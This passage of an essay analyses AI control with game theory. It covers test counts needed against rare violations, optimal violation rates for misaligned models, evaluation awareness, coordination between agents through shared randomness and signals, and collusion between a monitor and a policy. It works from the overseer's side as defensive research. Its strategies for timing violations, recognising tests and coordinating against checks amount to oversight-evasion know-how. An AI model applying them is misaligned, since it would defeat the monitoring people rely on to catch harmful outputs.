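| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 2,200 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 79% | 71.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 39% | 4% |

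So the worst case is a rare violation. A model that violated once in a hundred tasks would have only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, whereas one that violated once in 4,200 would usually pass. In the inspection game, the violation rate was low because the overseer had so much to lose from a missed violation. Here, the worst-case rate depends only on the number of tests and the number of real tasks.

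The bound holds for every value of *p*, whatever the model's motive. A model with a random fault that appears once in 14,000 tasks is just as likely to slip through as one that has worked out that this is the best rate.

The risk depends only on the ratio of tests to real tasks, so a fixed set of tests limits it less as the number of tasks grows. A clean run of 1,000 tests limits the risk to 3.5% if the model will do 100 tasks, but only to 99% if it will do a million. Once there are many tests per task, halving the risk takes about twice as many tests, and reducing it to 1% takes about 36 tests for each real task. Hardly any overseer could run that many tests for a product with millions of uses. Testing before deployment can therefore rule out frequent violations but not rare ones.

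### Checks on the real work

The overseer can also keep checking during deployment. In another example of our own, it audits a random share *q* of real outputs before releasing them and withdraws the model at the first violation it finds. The first violation escapes the audit with probability 1 − *q*, so the bound shrinks by that factor. With as many tests as tasks and an audit rate of 10%, the bound only falls from 25% to 22.5%.

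The same audits work far better against repeated violations. At an audit rate of *q*, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* violations escape before the overseer catches one, no matter how long the deployment lasts. At a rate of 10%, that is 9 violations. Without audits, a model that violated once in 14,000 tasks would commit about 70 violations in every million. Low audit rates are useful if the overseer can tolerate a few violations. If a single violation would be a disaster, the overseer has to check nearly every output that could contain one, and will probably need an AI monitor to do so at that scale.

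Audits of real work also have an advantage over tests because the overseer doesn't have to imitate a real task. If the overseer samples outputs after the work is done, an instance cannot know while working whether its own output will be audited.

### How the model's aims change the rate

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published model. In it, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if none reveals a violation, uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

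A clean test record is much weaker evidence of alignment when a misaligned assistant can choose how often it produces vulnerable code. If a misaligned assistant always did so on 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would leave odds of less than 1 in 20,000 that the assistant being tested is misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues instead let the assistant choose its rate, and suppose that it gets 1 point for each violation in deployment and nothing for compliance. Its best rate is then 1 in 1,001 tasks. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it introduces about 10 vulnerabilities on average. By Bayes' rule, a clean record lowers the company's suspicion from 50% to only 27% (own calculation).

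With the same number of tests and tasks, the worst rate in the table was 1 in 4,200. The rates differ because an assistant aiming for as many violations as possible accepts a larger risk of failing the tests than one that needs only a single violation.

The result changes a good deal if the assistant gets something from ordinary work. Let *u* be the value to it of a task on which it complies, where a violation is worth 1, and let *N* be the number of tests. Kovařík and colleagues derive a best violation rate of

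1 − [1/(1 − *u*)] × [*N*/(*N* + 1)].

This reaches zero when *u* is 1/(*N* + 1). After 1,000 tests, an assistant that values an honest task even a thousandth as much as a violation would comply every time (own calculation), because a violation would risk losing 10,000 honest tasks for a small gain. This conclusion depends heavily on the assistant being unable to tell when the tests are over.

Chen and colleagues study a less cooperative agent, which prefers no deployment to doing honest work in deployment. It does a single real task, gaining *R* if it violates and losing 1 if it complies. It would expect a loss from deployment if it complied with a probability above *R*/(*R* + 1), so its probability of complying never exceeds that threshold. With *R* = 99, it violates at least 1% of the time, and a long series of tests will almost surely expose it.

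Tests sometimes reveal such an agent before deployment, which Chen and colleagues call screening, and they give an agent that gets through a reason to comply more often, which they call disciplining. Which of these the overseer should aim for depends on the stakes. Suppose good work is worth *G* to the overseer and a violation does 1 unit of harm. The overseer would knowingly use a misaligned agent only if it complied with a probability above 1/(*G* + 1). If a violation does a thousand times as much harm as a good result does good, the agent must comply more than 99.9% of the time. An agent with *R* = 99 will not go beyond 99%, so the overseer should demand a perfect record and try to screen it out. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, 91% is enough. The overseer then does better with a more lenient rule that accepts slightly under 99% good results, because the agent will behave just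 well enough to pass and will still be worth using (own numbers). In AI control the harm is usually assumed to be large, so screening will be the more common aim.

### When the model can tell a test from the real thing

All these results assume that tests and real tasks look the same. A strategic model that recognises every test and cares only about what happens in deployment complies in the tests and commits violations afterwards. Its clean record is then no evidence of how it will behave in deployment, however many tests there are. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars' software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. In 2025 they cited released language models that had correctly recognised an evaluation.

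Kovařík and colleagues consider partial recognition, where a model usually sees nothing informative but occasionally sees proof of whether it is in a test or in deployment. If such proof is common in deployment, the model can comply whenever it is unsure and wait for a task that is certainly real, so more tests don't help. For example, if one real task in 1,000 contains proof, a deployment of 10,000 tasks almost certainly includes at least one such task (own example). If proof is common in tests and rare in deployment, a task without proof is probably real, so the model does best to violate there. Some tests will also lack proof, so adding tests raises the chance of catching the model.

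The overseer therefore has to make sure that everything the model might see in deployment also appears in tests. Chen and colleagues prove that this is enough in principle. If every signal has at least some fixed probability of appearing in each test, the overseer can screen out a misaligned agent almost perfectly by running enough tests, even if the signals are quite informative.

The number of tests needed may be very large, though. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 real tasks involve payments but only one of the 1,000 tests does. That is 0.002 tests per payment task, and the risk of a clean record followed by a violation can reach 98.6%, compared with 71.5% if the tests had the same mix of tasks as the real work (own example). Tewolde and colleagues include such problems in their 2026 collection, and note that an agent might never misbehave in one scenario because it hopes for a chance in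 another. An overseer should therefore count its tests separately for each kind of task.

Tests are also weaker when the overseer misses violations. If it notices only half of the violations in its tests, the effect is about the same as halving the number of tests. With one test per task, this raises the bound from 25% to 38% (own calculation). The number of tests makes no difference if the overseer cannot recognise the harm at all. Kovařík and colleagues model this case with a third action, "pretend", which looks like compliance but serves the AI system's aims as far as possible without any risk of detection. With this option, a misaligned system never has a reason to comply honestly.

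It is an open question whether developers can keep tests realistic. More capable AI systems will help write better tests but will also be better at recognizing when they are being tested, and Kovařík and colleagues don't claim to know which effect will be stronger.

### What memory is worth

If a model has full memory and knows that nine tests will come before one real task, it can comply on the tests and violate on the real task, with certain success. Without memory, its best chance of success is 3.9%, so statelessness helps the overseer greatly in this case.

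The overseer can recover some of the benefit by hiding the number of tests. Chen and colleagues propose drawing that number at random. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the real task is equally likely to be in any of ten positions, and a model with memory has a 10% chance of placing its first violation on the real task (my example). The chance falls further as the range grows.

But this works only if the overseer is bound by the draw. In one case out of ten it has to deploy the model untested, and it would surely prefer to run a few tests first. A model that reaches its tenth task can also infer that the task is real. An overseer that can change its mind won't deploy a model it distrusts at that point, so the ninth task becomes the last one that could be real, and the same argument applies to it. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing an agent with memory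 leaves the overseer no better off than deciding on its initial suspicion alone. Against an agent without memory, screening still works without commitment. But the overseer needs commitment to get the full benefit of disciplining, because once it is willing to deploy the agent whatever the tests show, the agent has no reason to behave.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player gains from memory by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. For the absentminded driver, this ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. For the model that faces nine tests, it is about 26 (own calculations). The paper also proves an upper limit on the ratio for a player who acts alone and faces no outside chance events. The limit depends on how often the player must make the same decision and how varied its choices have to be, and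 the ratio in the nine-test example equals the limit.

Memory can also harm the player who has it. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that offers a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice leaves with a small compensation. If it cheats later, it takes her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over has good reason to cooperate throughout, so Alice can trust it and both profit. A Bobble with perfect memory would behave during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and never starts, so both are worse off, possibly by an arbitrarily large factor. An AI system that wanted to be useful to people and to keep being used could therefore benefit from being unable to remember.

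### Testing as simulation

Alice's free trial resembles a simulation, and there is a small literature on games in which one player can simulate another. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), a player can give up some of its payoff to learn what its opponent will do in the actual game. Simulation is possible if the opponent is a program whose code the player can run, and it can create trust where cooperation would otherwise fail. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) adds that an AI agent cannot tell a good enough simulation from reality, so it has to act without knowing which one it is in.

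Testing a stateless instance can miss a violation because the deployed instance makes its own random draw. If the overseer could rerun each real task in advance with the same draw, one simulation per task would reveal every violation. With independent draws and one test per task, the chance that the test shows no violation but the deployed instance commits one can be as high as 25%. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies players that can randomise in this way. An overseer that controls the source of the randomness may be able to reduce the risk by checking an output and then releasing that same output, which amounts to an audit.

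### Whether a model could find its best rule

Finding the worst rate in the testing example took only a few lines of algebra. In general, finding the best strategy for a player with imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard even if the player faces only one kind of situation and the game lasts at most three moves.

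Worst-case hardness is weak evidence of how hard typical cases are. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) generated 61 problems, including some in which an agent is deployed only if it behaves well in every simulation. The commercial optimiser Gurobi, which guarantees the best answer if it finishes, solved only the small ones. On a simulation problem with about 13,000 decision points and outcomes, it took over four minutes, while regret matching, a simple method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, found the same answer in about a second. On a simulation problem with 540,000, regret matching reached a value of 8.54 in 19 seconds, while Gurobi had reached only 6.41 when it hit its four-hour limit.

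Fast methods can still settle on a poor rule. In a small example from the same work, the agent gets 10 for taking the bad action in deployment and 1 for taking the good one. Before deployment there are up to two simulations, each of which goes ahead with probability 4/5. If the agent always takes the bad action, it gets 2 on average, because it reaches deployment untested one time in five. Its best rule is to take the good action 55% of the time, which averages 2.43. But taking the good action 2% of the time is slightly worse than never taking it, so a method that starts from never taking it and improves the rule in small steps may stay there (own calculation). Training also changes a model in small steps, so a trained model might violate much more often than would be best for it. Tests would then expose it sooner, but an overseer can hardly count on that.

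If the overseer chooses its strategy at the same time as the model, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a forgetful penalty taker. She picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If either player favours one side, the other can take advantage, so in an equilibrium both would have to choose each side half the time. But then her two choices would disagree half the time, and she would do better to choose left both times. The goalkeeper would respond by jumping left, and she would switch to right. The game has no Nash equilibrium unless she can toss a coin beforehand and remember the result.

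An overseer that fixes its rule in advance avoids this difficulty. The model then only has to maximise its payoff against a known rule, and a best strategy always exists, even if it is hard to compute.

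## Two agents against one overseer: what a shared plan is worth

The copies in the last section worked separately, and a violation by any one of them was enough to do harm. Some violations need two agents. One may have to make a change and another approve it, or each may supply a part that is harmless by itself. Whether the agents can act on a shared plan then matters a great deal, and we can calculate how much using adversarial team games, in which players with the same payoff face one opponent.

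### Separate draws and joint plans

Von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the standard solution for a team without shared randomness in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. The teammates can choose their odds together but must make their random draws separately. The opponent learns the odds, though not the draws, and gives its best reply. The team picks the odds that leave it best off after that reply. If two agents use mixed strategies *x* and *y*, the overseer uses *z*, and *U* is the team's expected payoff, the value to the team is

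max over *x* and *y* of [ min over *z* of *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) ].

In the correlated version, the team instead draws a joint plan at random and in secret, using the best probabilities it can choose. As Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, the team is then equivalent to a single player whose actions are joint plans. The game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies.

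There is also an equilibrium when the team members randomize separately. According to Schulman and Vazirani's *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (2019), von Stengel and Koller's main result is that the opponent always has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with the team's best separately randomized strategies, and that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

### One quarter or one half

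Suppose two agents each put half of a flaw into file A or file B. The halves do harm only in the same file, and the overseer has time to check only one file. The agents succeed if they choose the same file and the overseer checks the other (own example).

Suppose the agents independently choose A with probabilities *x* and *y*. If the overseer checks B, they succeed with probability *xy*. If it checks A, they succeed with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). An overseer that knows *x* and *y* checks the file that gives them the lower probability of success. The product of the two probabilities is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*). Since *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) are each at most 1/4, this product is at most 1/16, so the lower probability is at most 1/4. The agents reach 1/4 by each choosing A half the time.

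If the agents share a coin flip that the overseer cannot see, they can both choose A on heads and both choose B on tails. Their choices then always match, and they succeed with probability 1/2 whichever file the overseer checks, which is double their chance without the coin. They can't do better, because an overseer that picks a file at random will find any matching pair half the time.

In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) gets the same two values from a game with three pennies, which the team wins if all three show the same side.

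The advantage of a shared coin grows with the number of agents. Suppose that *k* agents must all choose the same file, and let *x̄* be the average of their probabilities of choosing A. If they choose independently, the chance that all choose A is at most *x̄*^*k*, because a product of *k* probabilities is at most the *k*th power of their average. Likewise, the chance that all choose B is at most (1 − *x̄*)^*k*. Either *x̄* or 1 − *x̄* is at most 1/2, so the overseer can limit the agents' chance of success to 1/2^*k*. Schulman and Vazirani use this argument for a similar game. With a shared coin, the agents still succeed half the time.

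| Agents needed | Success with separate draws | Success with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Requiring ten approvals for a dangerous action is therefore excellent protection against ten agents that act separately, but it is no better than requiring two if the agents can all base their choices on the same coin flip.

Basilico and colleagues prove that if *k* agents have *m* actions each and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best joint plan is worth at most *m*^(*k* − 1) times as much as the best the agents can do by randomizing independently. The game with two files reaches this limit for every *k*. Their proof also gives a method for a team that can no longer coordinate its random choices. One agent takes each action with the same probability as under the joint plan, and each of the others picks with equal probability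 among the actions it might take under that plan. The team then keeps at least 1/*m*^(*k* − 1) of the plan's value.

Few games are that extreme. Suppose there are two agents and ten files, and the overseer still checks only one. With a shared random draw, the agents succeed 90% of the time. If they draw separately and use all ten files equally, they rarely pick the same file and succeed only 9% of the time. They do best to ignore eight of the files, which brings them back to 25% (own calculation). The joint plan is therefore worth 3.6 times as much as the best separate draws, well below the limit of 10. Going from two files to ten helps the agents only if they share randomness.

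### Who has to choose first

The figure of 1/4 assumes the overseer knows the agents' odds before it picks its own. Farina shows that the order matters. If the overseer announces it will check each file half the time, the agents can both choose A and succeed half the time without any coin. Any other announced odds are worse for the overseer, because the agents will both choose the file it checks less often.

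In the zero-sum games of the earlier sections, the overseer could announce its odds without doing any worse, but here announcing them doubles the agents' chance of success. The minimax theorem fails because separate agents cannot produce every mixture of joint plans, so the team does worse when it has to choose first. To benefit from the agents' lack of shared randomness, the overseer has to find out how they behave, for example by running more copies of the model, and respond to it. If they nearly always choose A, it can check A and reduce their success almost to zero.

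Separate agents can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose (own example) both always choose A and the overseer always checks A. The agents never succeed, but neither can do better by switching alone, because an agent that moves to B places only half of the flaw there. This is a Nash equilibrium with a value of zero. Basilico and colleagues prove that the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse for the team than the best one, even with two agents, two actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1. Copies of a model might be in this position if training has given them the same predictable habit.

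The overseer's side can have the same weakness if it consists of several reviewers who work separately. Schulman and Vazirani describe a game between two teams of *k* players, each of whom picks 0 or 1. A team whose members all pick the same number beats a team whose members don't. If both teams are unanimous, the result depends on whether they picked the same number. If neither is, the game is a tie. Otherwise the winners get 1 and the losers −1. With a shared coin on each side, both teams would average 0. Without shared coins, the team that has to commit first to its members' probabilities averages −0.5 if it has two members and −0.998 if it has ten. An overseer with several reviewers should therefore draw up one random schedule for all of them and keep it secret.

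### Games with several moves

When agents each make a single choice at the same time, a plan made beforehand can settle anything they would need to tell each other. In longer games, they may learn different things during play. Celli and Gatti extend both solutions to such games by letting a joint plan cover every situation an agent might meet. They also add the case where agents can send messages during play.

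Their example of the spy, who observes but never acts, fits the game with two files. Suppose a third teammate can see which file the overseer has chosen before the other two act. The team's chances are then as follows (my own example).

| | Messages | Shared plan only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teammate sees the check | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A teammate sees the check | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Messages add nothing in the top row, because neither agent has new information to share, but they make success certain in the bottom row.

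Celli and Gatti also build games in which these gaps grow with the number of possible endings. With 1,024 endings, a shared plan can be worth 256 times as much as separate play, and messages can be worth 32 times as much as a plan. Every agent in these games has to match the opponent's choice exactly, which helps explain why the random games Celli and Gatti tested showed such small losses.

Shared randomness has another use when agents can speak only in public. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* describes a game in which one player sees a random bit and announces a bit to everyone. A teammate and an opponent then guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent wrong. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand, they can use it to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed. The opponent then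 learns nothing from the announcement, so the team wins half the time instead of a quarter. Reading every message is therefore a weaker safeguard for an overseer if the agents share a secret random draw.

### When successes simply add up

Coordination has a different effect if each agent can do harm alone. Suppose that each of two agents puts a complete flaw into one of two files, and the overseer checks one file at random. Each flaw escapes with probability 1/2, so one flaw escapes on average, whichever files the agents choose. Coordinating their choices changes only how much the number of escaped flaws varies (own example).

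| | Both in the same file | Separate draws | One in each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of escapes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one escapes | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance that both escape | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Average number of escapes if the overseer discards both files after finding a flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the overseer cares only about the average number of escapes, coordination makes no difference. If a single escape would be a disaster, the agents do best to split up. They can do this without a coin flip, but they need different roles, which identical copies with identical instructions have no way to assign. Each copy would have to randomize independently, like the absentminded driver at each exit, giving a 75% chance of at least one escape.

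The last row shows that the overseer's response can make coordination matter. Discarding everything after finding one flaw halves the average number of escapes if the agents choose their files with separate coin flips. It makes no difference if they share a coin flip, because both flaws are in the same file and either both escape or neither does.

*Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a computer network game with a more general form of the additive structure. Several attackers each choose one node, and a defender cleans a connected group of nodes of a fixed size. Each attacker tries to avoid being caught, and the defender tries to catch as many as possible on average. The defender's best strategy makes the least protected node as safe as it can be, and every attacker then chooses among the nodes with that lowest level of protection. If the defender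 can clean three nodes on a ring of ten, it can protect each node with probability 3/10, so it catches 6 of 20 attackers on average (my numbers).

Akrida and colleagues prove that this game has the same equilibria whether the attackers act independently or a central planner controls them all. The planner gives the attackers no advantage because each attacker's chance of escape depends only on its own node and on the defender. The defender can work out its strategy as if there were only one attacker.

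The same reasoning applies to any game in which the team's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent and the overseer. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so only each agent's own probability of choosing each action matters. Agents that randomize independently with those probabilities do as well as they would under any joint plan (own argument). Coordination can matter only if some part of the payoff depends on several agents at once, for example because both agents are needed, because a second success adds nothing, or because the discovery of one agent ruins the others' attempts.

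A policy and a monitor meet this condition, since a violation gets through only if the policy commits it and the monitor does not flag it. But they act in turn, and the monitor reads the policy's output. If the monitor can recognise the violation, it can coordinate with the policy without shared randomness. Denying agents shared randomness is more useful when they act at the same time or cannot see each other's work.

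### The team as one forgetful player

We can also understand the coin through the coordinator from the opening section, who moves for every teammate but cannot carry knowledge from one to the next. *Efficient representations* matches the two kinds of team strategy to two ways a single player like this can randomise. A joint plan corresponds to one draw before the game that settles every later move, while separate draws by the teammates correspond to a fresh draw at each decision.

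The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equally good for a player who remembers everything. Such a player can adjust its later choices to fit its earlier ones. A forgetful player can't, but it can coordinate its choices by drawing a plan in advance. Conversely, one can turn a zero-sum game between two forgetful players into a team game by assigning each kind of situation a player might face to a different teammate. This equivalence doesn't cover players who can meet the same situation twice without knowing it, such as the absentminded driver.

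The forgetful penalty taker from the last section is playing the two-file game, because her two choices have to match. Her game has no Nash equilibrium unless she can remember a coin flip, but two separate agents have one with a payoff of 1/4. In that equilibrium both agents choose at random, and neither gains by changing its own choice, because the other still matches it only half the time. The penalty taker can change both choices together, so she would rather pick left twice. A red team of separate agents might therefore settle for a result that a single planner with the same goal would reject.

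### Why the best strategies are hard to find

Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard in general, like finding the best rule for the forgetful player in the last section. The difficulty comes from products such as *xy* in the game with two files. If the agents mix two good joint plans by averaging their separate probabilities, one agent will sometimes follow the first plan while the other follows the second, so the standard methods for zero-sum games don't work.

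Approximation is also hard. Basilico and colleagues consider a method that tries combinations of simple strategies. For two agents with ten actions each, it needs more than 2^87 attempts to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the payoff range. They also point out that the best probabilities can be irrational even when the game has only three different payoffs.

If the agents see the same coin flip and each moves only once, linear programming finds the best joint plan. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. In games with several moves, the best plan is hard to find even for small teams, and *Efficient representations* shows that the computation required depends mainly on how much each teammate knows that the others don't. If the agents can exchange messages freely, the problem becomes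 easy again, because they can act as a single player who remembers everything.

A team might settle for any Nash equilibrium instead of the best one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) shows that a method that improves the team's strategy in small steps reaches an approximate equilibrium in reasonable time if only moderate accuracy is required. The equilibrium may be a poor one for the team, such as the one in which both agents always choose the file that the overseer always checks.

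Such worst-case results offer an overseer little reassurance, because a team can do a lot of damage with a strategy that is good but not optimal. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained together learned to attach a shared meaning to an initially meaningless random signal, and came close to the best joint plan in its test games. A later section covers experiments on whether language models coordinate without such training.

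A team that can exchange messages is the strongest opponent and also the easiest to analyse. The overseer can therefore calculate its checks against that team and know that the true risk is no higher than it calculated, however well the agents actually coordinate.

### When the agents want different things

These results all assume that the teammates have the same payoff. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) drops that assumption. Its main example is a version of the game of chicken, where each of two teammates can give way or dare. The opponent has one clearly better action and always takes it, which leaves the teammates with the following payoffs.

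| | Teammate 2 gives way | Teammate 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Teammate 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the best total the two agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium is about 9.3. They would get 12 if both gave way, and an analyst who looked only at the team's total would predict this. But each agent would rather dare if the other gives way, and if both dare, they get nothing.

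Zhang proposes a solution in which a mediator draws a joint plan and privately tells each teammate its part. No teammate can gain by ignoring its instruction, and the opponent's strategy must be a best reply to the plan. In this example, the best such plan has both teammates give way half the time and each dare alone a quarter of the time. A teammate told to give way expects 14/3 whether or not it obeys, and one told to dare gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Their combined payoff averages 10.5. A shared plan is still valuable to teammates with different aims, but it is worth less to them because it must give each one a reason to follow it.

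Zhang proves that the loss from ignoring such differences has no upper limit. The proof scales up the payoffs, and the loss grows with them. It also assumes that both teammates abandon the plan at once. If only one did, the total would still be 9. The result is therefore a reason to check that a group acts as a team before treating it as one, but it doesn't show that such groups usually abandon their shared plans.

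The cautious assumption for an overseer is that the agents have identical aims. If the overseer loses exactly what the agents gain in total, agents with different aims can't do more damage than a team with one aim, since the team could adopt the same plan (own argument). Differences between the agents' aims then help the overseer, which may be able to create them by rewarding one agent for reporting another.

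### What the overseer gains by separating the agents

Without a shared coin, two agents that must make the same choice succeed half as often, and the success rate of ten such agents falls from one half to about a thousandth. The overseer gets this benefit only if it can respond to the agents' odds. In the two-file game, an overseer that publishes its own odds and sticks to them gains nothing from removing the coin.

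Separating the agents helps the overseer less if their choices still tend to match. If two agents each choose A and B equally often and make the same choice in a share *s* of cases, they succeed with probability *s*/2. If they choose independently, *s* = 1/2 and they succeed 25% of the time. If copies of a model agreed 80% of the time because of their common training, they would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they always agreed (own example).

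Removing every source of shared randomness is difficult in practice. Farina notes that a common clock is enough, because players can turn the time into a random number that selects their plan. A date, a task number or a passage of text that both agents read could serve the same purpose. But the signal helps the agents only while the overseer cannot predict how they will use it. An overseer that sees the same signal and can run the same model on it may be able to work out the plan and check the right file every time, in which case the agents would have been better off randomizing separately.

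The benefit of blocking messages between the agents depends on what they can observe. If one agent can see the overseer's check in advance, blocking messages reduces their success from 100% to 50%. If neither can see it, blocking messages changes nothing, as long as they already share a plan. An overseer that can't block every channel may therefore do nearly as well by hiding its checks until the work is finished.

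Neither measure reduces the average harm when each agent can succeed alone and the harms from their successes add up. To reduce it, the overseer has to check more of the work or make each check more reliable.

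## When the supervisor can be won over: Tirole's model of collusion

Unlike the teammates in the last section, a monitor works for the overseer, who runs it to learn about violations. The overseer can therefore try to make reporting more attractive to the monitor than silence. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in human supervisors who may side with the people they supervise, and they have a simple formula for the reward that keeps a supervisor honest. The formula applies only partly to AI systems, because a monitor that shares the policy's aim would stay silent even without a bribe.

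### Principal, supervisor and agent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studied organisations with three levels. (Economists usually date the model to 1986, when a journal published the paper.) The principal owns the organisation but lacks the time or knowledge to watch the work. The supervisor only gathers information about the agent, who does the work. Tirole's examples include a manager, foreman and worker, and a restaurant owner, head waiter and waiter. In AI control, the overseer is the principal, the monitor is the supervisor and the policy is the agent.

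Wu (2010), in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, summarises the set-up of the 1986 version. The agent's work earns a profit

*x* = *θ* + *e*,

where *θ* is the agent's productivity, which is either high or low, and *e* is its effort. The principal sees only the profit, so it can't tell a productive agent who takes it easy from an unproductive one who works hard. After the principal has offered a contract, the agent learns *θ*, and the supervisor either learns it too or learns nothing. The agent then chooses its effort, the supervisor reports, and the principal pays both of them according to the profit and the report.

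A supervisor who has learned *θ* can prove it or claim to have seen nothing, but cannot prove anything false. Economists call this hard information, which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) describes as verifiable but hideable. Tirole gives the example of an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces. If five are faulty, the engineer can show the principal two and keep quiet about the rest, but can't show six. A monitor that finds a flaw in a program and can demonstrate it with a failing test is in the same position.

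If nobody could bribe the supervisor, a fixed wage would be enough to keep him honest, since he would gain nothing by lying. But a fixed wage gives him no reason to turn down a favour. Tirole assumes that the agent and the supervisor can make a side deal that the principal cannot see. The favours are seldom money, because money is easy to trace. Workers may avoid strikes and complaints that would cause trouble for their foreman, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Even if the principal notices such a favour, it may be unable to prove what the favour was for, because the contractor can say the official was hired for his talent.

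The supervisor could in principle make a similar deal with the principal and be loyal in return for favours. Tirole thinks a deal with the agent is usually easier to enforce, because the agent knows roughly what the supervisor saw and can tell whether he kept the deal. The principal would need a very long relationship with the supervisor to find out.

### The price of silence

Suppose the principal wants a certain profit, and producing it costs an unproductive agent 150 in effort and a productive one 50 (own example). If the principal can't tell which kind it has, it must pay 150, because an unproductive agent would refuse less. A productive agent then gains 100. If the supervisor proves that the agent is productive, the principal can pay 50 for the same profit, and the agent loses its gain. The supervisor's silence is therefore worth *S* = 100 to the agent.

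The agent would pay up to *S* for that silence, but some of the bribe may be lost on the way, because a favour can be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent, or because the two have to spend something on hiding it. Let *k* be the share that reaches the supervisor. He can then get at most *kS* for keeping quiet. If the principal pays a reward *R* for proof, reporting is at least as good for him as silence when

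*R* ≥ *kS*.

With *S* = 100 and *k* = 0.5, the reward has to be 50. Even if the agent offers its whole 100, the supervisor gets only 50 of it, so the agent can't outbid the principal. (At exactly 50 the supervisor is indifferent, and a slightly larger reward makes it prefer the reward to the bribe.) A scheme that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning that no group gains by a side agreement. No bribe is paid, but the possibility of one costs the principal 50 every time the supervisor finds proof.

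According to *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, the 1986 model had no such losses, so *k* was 1, and Tirole added them in a 1992 version. The condition is still used. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), a study of agents who evaluate one another's work, suggests giving evaluators incentives so strong that even the largest possible bribe could not sway them.

The condition also implies that harsher penalties for the agent require a larger reward to keep the monitor honest. In the inspection game, where the agent gains *g* from a missed violation and loses *c* from a caught one, a monitor's silence is worth *g* + *c* to the agent. With *g* = 1, *c* = 9 and *k* = 0.5, the monitor's reward must be 5. Raising *c* to 99 lets the overseer audit less, but it raises the necessary reward to 50 (own calculation). Tirole makes a related point about firms, which use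 much weaker incentives than economic theory would otherwise recommend. One reason may be that strong incentives would give supervisors and workers too much to gain from colluding.

### When the supervisor is still worth employing

Suppose the supervisor finds proof in one case out of five, and each proof saves the principal 100 but requires it to pay a reward of 50. The principal then gains 10 per case on average, so the supervisor is worth employing for any fixed wage below 10 per case. If *k* were 1, the reward would equal the whole saving (own example).

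Rewarding the monitor for reporting looks more worthwhile in AI control, because the overseer's gain from a report is mainly the harm it avoids. In the inspection game, that harm was 1,000 and the monitor's silence was worth 10 to the agent. Even if the monitor received all 10 as a bribe, a reward equal to 1% of the harm would be enough.

Still, Tirole has an example in which the principal gains nothing from having a supervisor. The supervisor, an engineer, inspects the worker's pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can always understate the number of faults, and the two can make side payments without loss. They therefore choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money, so the worker has no reason to take care.

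It may seem that a large enough reward for reporting faults would solve this, but then the pair could produce faults on purpose and share the reward. In the inspection game, the agent would accept the loss of *c* if the monitor passed on enough of the reward. Only a share *k* arrives, so a staged violation pays if *kR* is greater than *c*. To rule out both bribes and staged violations, the reward has to satisfy

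*k*(*g* + *c*) ≤ *R* ≤ *c*/*k*.

With *g* = 1, *c* = 9 and *k* = 0.5, any reward from 5 to 18 works. With *k* = 1, the reward would have to be at least 10 and at most 9, which is impossible (own calculation). The problem didn't arise in the first example because an agent can't choose its productivity.

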